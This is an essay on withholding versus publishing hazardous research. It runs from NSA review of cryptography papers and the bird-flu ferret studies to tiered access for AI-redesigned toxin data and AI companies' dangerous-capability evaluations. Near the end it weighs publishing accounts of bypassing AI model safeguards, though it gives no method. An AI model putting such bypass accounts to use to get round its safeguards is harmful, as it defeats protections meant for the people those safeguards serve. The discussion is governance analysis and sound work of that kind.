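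In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected mandatory review, partly because its members had no clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply.

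Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under a voluntary system by 1982. It thought two of them affected national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could be published before reviewers caught it, since journals were considering the papers at the same time. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that the voluntary system had failed. Wallerstein's count can't settle whether it did, because it covers only the papers that authors chose to send.

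The system was also easy to run. Wallerstein points out that only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its reviewers understood the papers. An agency that tried to review AI safety papers today would face far more of them, from people it had never met, and the expertise needed to judge the hazards would be spread across several agencies.

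### Classified or unrestricted

Government funding gave officials another way to control research. In 1980 the NSA objected to two cryptography proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, that the National Science Foundation was considering. The foundation funded both. Its letter to Adleman required him to report results that might need to be secret and to hold off publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

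A National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 recommended limits on such contract clauses. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The reviewers represented scientists, who stood to benefit from that conclusion, but they took the government's worries seriously and included Wallerstein's study as an appendix.

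President Reagan accepted much of the argument in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify them. Officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

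The directive protects researchers from vague pressure, since an official who wants to stop a paper needs a legal ground to classify it. But it provides no option between classifying research and making it public, and much safeguard research needs one. A set of test questions about pathogens may be too risky to post online but useless if only people with clearances can read it.

Some observers thought the protection was weaker than it looked. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive also doesn't cover research that a company funds and keeps private, which includes most of what AI developers learn about their own models.

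### The Fink report

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, biologists expected the government to restrict their work. A National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink tried to design a better approach. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, covered dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a disease spread more easily.

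The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing. University biosafety committees would look at proposals, journals would decide what to print, and a national board would advise them. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but gave it no power to block a paper.

The big advantage of reviewing a project before it starts is that there are no results to hide yet. By the time a journal receives a paper, the researchers, their colleagues and often a conference audience already know the main finding.

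### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them, and officials started working on one.

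The attempt to share the withheld details of the flu papers with only selected recipients failed. A government agency that held the missing pages might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, and export controls applied to some foreign recipients. Flu laboratories worldwide had a plausible need for the details, which they could compare with viruses found in birds, and nobody had agreed on who would choose among the laboratories. In February 2012, experts who met at the World Health Organization favored publishing the full papers after a delay.

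The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions clarified some points, including how dangerous the viruses were to the ferrets, and the board had heard new evidence that the details could help with surveillance. It also noted that countries share flu samples on the understanding that they will share information too. Fouchier still needed an export license from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

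No attacker is known to have used the papers, but this only weakly supports publishing them, because an attacker would also have needed rare laboratory skills and someone could still misuse the information. The trimmed version would not have hidden much. People had known since 2011 that such a virus was possible, roughly how the teams had approached the problem, and that the work had alarmed a government.

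### Current policy on dangerous biology

US policy has since moved toward stopping the research itself. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend what he called dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. NIH issued two sets of instructions that May and June to carry out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, 40 projects have remained suspended since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

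*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules on July 20, 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy and prohibits federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Most of the Fink committee's categories reappear in some form, but as grounds for refusing funding rather than for closer review.

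Work that only might lead to such an outcome goes to a new review body of officials and experts. It should answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Scientists must state in writing whether the rules cover their project. The body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the rules do not apply. Violators can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

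The policy controls experiments tightly but leaves publication largely to journals. It suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for worrying papers, and scientists must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy doesn't explain how a university without access to secrets would recognize such information. A funding agency can also set conditions in a grant on sharing information. Those conditions look like the kind of restriction NSDD-189 was meant to prevent, though the government could point to the statute it cites as authority for the policy.

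SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The microbiology society ASM warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy says it doesn't prohibit developing vaccines and other medical defenses, but a cautious university may still turn down a defensive project if a mistake could cost it five years of funding.

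The policy is much less strict about purely computational research, which it allows unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology instead. People who build biology safeguards for AI models can therefore mostly continue their work. They may have more trouble if they need a laboratory to test whether something a model designed is dangerous.

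### The DNA screening study

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 depended on that kind of computational work. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer for a case study they were preparing for a workshop on AI and biology. They found that the order-screening software used by four DNA companies missed nearly all the new versions. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that a White House biosecurity official at the workshop held up the paper and told the team they probably shouldn't distribute it.

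According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, the team spent 10 months working privately with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and officials to test and repair the screening software. This follows a practice from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker and delays publication until users have a fix. The updated software caught almost all the sequences that the team considered potentially hazardous. Nobody made any of the proteins these sequences encode, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

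The team then asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish. Some wanted everything released so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first manuscript because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told The Tech that this was unsurprising, since the description was meant to keep bad actors from reproducing it.

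Managed access resolved the deadlock. *Science* published the paper, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

### Who gets the data

A scientist who wants the screening data applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most important software. Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to what they receive and includes a promise not to pass it on.

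These grounds resemble a clearance and a need to know, but without the government investigation. Microsoft's description mentions no citizenship requirement, so a foreign researcher could apply, though export controls might still limit what they receive. An independent researcher without a well-known employer may find "affiliation" the hardest part of the form. The description also mentions no appeal, and if the committee rejected someone without giving reasons, they would have little basis for contesting the decision.

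The designers planned for problems that government secrecy handles badly. Material can move to an open tier when the risk falls, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, which most people who discover a hazard couldn't afford to do.

Several differences probably explain why managed access worked in 2025 and failed in 2012. A private nonprofit is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The screening team had about two years to make arrangements, while the officials in 2012 had weeks. The companies that most needed the screening results already had their fixes when the paper came out, so few people urgently needed the restricted details. In the bird flu case, laboratories were supposed to use the details to watch for a pandemic.

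Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the data, through carelessness, theft or bad intentions. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with 20 users and 63% with 1,000. The rate is invented, and real users would not be independent, but data that a thousand laboratories need is unlikely to stay secret for long.

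### Levels for biological data

Most managed access so far covers a single study or product. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose rules for a whole field. They would sort newly created data by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills, and leave nearly all biological data open.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
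|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses survive, change hosts or escape detection | Users with a confirmed identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
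| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening of users in advance, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their programs to the data instead of downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them, and may refuse to release a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study medical records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used such environments for large-scale AI training. Because that would need expensive secure computers, they ask Congress to pay for a shared system.

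Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. Two biological AI models whose developers left out data on certain viruses did worse on tasks about those viruses. But some models can predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues say that if this holds generally, they would have to revise the levels, which are based on the assumption that data from experiments on how viruses behave are the most dangerous.

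At the NIH, committees can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and applicants have little chance of appealing. To avoid these problems, Bloomfield and colleagues would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write clear rules, guarantee researchers a decision by a set deadline, and send appeals to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees. By contrast, the July policy relies on a review body set up by the agencies that fund the research, and it does not ban any research that companies fund themselves.

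Outbreaks are the hardest test for the proposal, which would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but only after officials recognize one. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem. Scientists posted the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, when doctors had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and laboratories began designing tests and vaccines from it within days. Under the proposal, a plain genome would probably start at level 1, where access is fairly easy, but the security benefit would not have justified a week spent on applications.

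Others want to control the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January framework from the nonprofit NTI that divides biological AI tools into four risk levels, with stricter checks on users at each higher level. The framework recommends letting people use a risky tool on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and keep safeguards in place. The post's author, an academic who sits on promotion committees, thinks the framework overlooks scientists' incentives. Promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and most would give no credit for a carefully restricted release that costs money to maintain every year.

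### The case for withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the worry behind these schemes in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. A weapon blueprint is dangerous because of its details, which an author can cut from a paper. A general idea can be dangerous even without details if it shows people that something is possible. Drawing attention to information can also be dangerous, because a warning may show attackers which of many public facts are worth their time.

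A 1999 al-Qaeda memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, is evidence of that last danger. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy the weapons were to make. The group isn't known to have built a working one, but the memo shows that warnings can reach the wrong readers even when they contain no instructions.

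The strongest argument for withholding a finding is that publication is irreversible. Someone who withholds a finding can still release it later, when there may be a repair or a better understanding of the risk. This matters most for hazards without a quick repair. A DNA company can update its software in months, but there is no comparable way to update the human immune system.

Individual judgment is also unreliable when many people hold the same secret. If five teams independently discover a hazard, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. The least cautious team decides for everyone, so a finder who is inclined to publish should ask why others have not. Horvitz's team did something similar when it consulted officials and outside experts.

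The secrecy around the American graphite measurements of 1940 is still the best evidence that withholding a result can work, though few people knew the result and the war made even a short delay valuable.

### The case for openness

People who favor openness answer that secrets often leak or are rediscovered. Between 1970 and 1974, British intelligence scientists invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. They kept the work secret, but American academics published the same ideas starting in 1976. Other secrets last longer. The attack that DES's designers discovered in 1974 stayed out of the open literature for 16 years. The *Progressive* case shows how a determined outsider can assemble a secret from public sources, and AI models make that quicker. Someone who finds a hazard therefore has to estimate how long it will stay secret and what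 defenders can do in that time.

Openness also brings in people no committee would have thought to invite. If the engineers at the 1977 symposium had obeyed Meyer's letter, the NSA might have kept an advantage for a few more years, but banks, shops and ordinary users would have waited longer for the encryption that now protects them. Wallerstein wrote in 1982 that too much secrecy could itself harm national security by leaving businesses open to electronic sabotage. Reviewers tend to underestimate the benefits of openness because they can picture a particular attacker more easily than thousands of future users.

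Outsiders also find errors. Blaze found the flaw in Clipper that the cleared panel's first report had not covered, and outside researchers measured how often Claude Fable 5 refused medical questions. The screening study is a partial counterexample, since a small private group repaired the software without public help. That worked because the affected companies were few and easy to find, though the group still can't know what a wider one would have caught.

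Evidence about excessive classification is relevant to the fourth choice, giving the finding to the government. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, guessed that about half of all decisions to keep information secret were unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought three-quarters of the secret material he read for it should not have been secret. These are impressions, but neither person had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The errors inspectors found in 34% of documents in 2024 are firmer evidence of carelessness, though a document with a faulty marking can still deserve protection.

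Officials' predictions of harm have a mixed record as well. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued the government's case before the Supreme Court against publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. Because the Papers were a history, this case is better evidence about the motives for secrecy than about the danger of publishing technical details such as weapon designs.

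Someone who finds a hazard and goes to the government should therefore expect officials to be cautious for too long. Davida got no reasons and no end date. The White House official who warned Horvitz's team left the decision to the team, and the study became public two years later.

### What AI companies withhold

AI companies make these choices whenever they test a model for dangerous abilities. They can publish a score, the questions, the model's answers or an account of how someone got past a safeguard. These differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. The answers may be instructions for causing harm, and publishing an account of a bypass is like disclosing an unpatched software flaw. A score mostly shows that a model is good at something, which an attacker could learn by using it.

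The case for withholding scores is fairly weak for a released model. It is stronger for an unreleased one, since a high score might encourage someone to steal the model, or for a subject where the result itself reveals which obstacle a model removes. Anthropic doesn't publish even the NNSA's general scores. The agency may have good reasons for that, but outsiders can't compare models or tell whether the unpublished results are reassuring or worrying. The halt to CAISI's public reports has made this worse.

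Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to weapons, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions showed. A company could reduce suspicion by explaining each omission and giving a date for reconsidering it, as the IBBIS system allows for its data. Once the company has fixed a bypass and checked that the fix works on the other models it still offers, it has much less reason to hide the general lesson.

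The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because just one of five developers can make dangerous test questions available to everyone by publishing them. But secrecy can also do harm, since developers who all keep the same discovery private must each make the same mistake before learning from it. Managed access between developers could help, with a body like the Frontier Model Forum or IBBIS passing test questions and failures to other companies' safety teams. Universities and small developers would need access too, or the richest companies would have the best defenses.

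### Stronger models for vetted defenders

Some companies apply managed access to the models themselves, as Anthropic does with Project Glasswing and its program for life scientists.

Giving vetted users access to a model on a company's servers is safer than sharing data in one respect. A vetted user who downloads a dataset keeps it, but the company can log what people do with its model and cut off anyone who misuses it. The company can therefore admit more people and correct its mistakes about some of them later. However, a hacker who steals an approved user's password gets the same access, so the company has to keep watching after it approves someone.

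The company also decides who counts as a defender. It can check identity, employer and purpose, much as IBBIS does. But it has commercial reasons to prefer large customers, and officials may influence the list, as the Commerce Department did in June. A hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the tool as much as a bank does but be much less likely to get it. The protections that Bloomfield and colleagues want for data, including clear rules, a deadline and an independent appeal, would suit these programs too.

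How much the public gains depends on what the vetted users repair. A bank that uses the model to fix its own network makes itself safer, while a volunteer who uses it to fix software that millions of computers run makes everyone who installs the update safer, including people who would never pass the vetting. A company that can give access to only a limited number of users could therefore do more good by giving some of the first places to people who maintain shared software.

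The head start may also be short. If attackers already have models about as good as Mythos, as the security experts' letter in June implied, withholding a strong model hurts ordinary defenders more than attackers. This argument is weaker for biology, where a model's help could matter to the few people with harmful aims, while most hospitals and laboratories could not use the same help to protect anyone.
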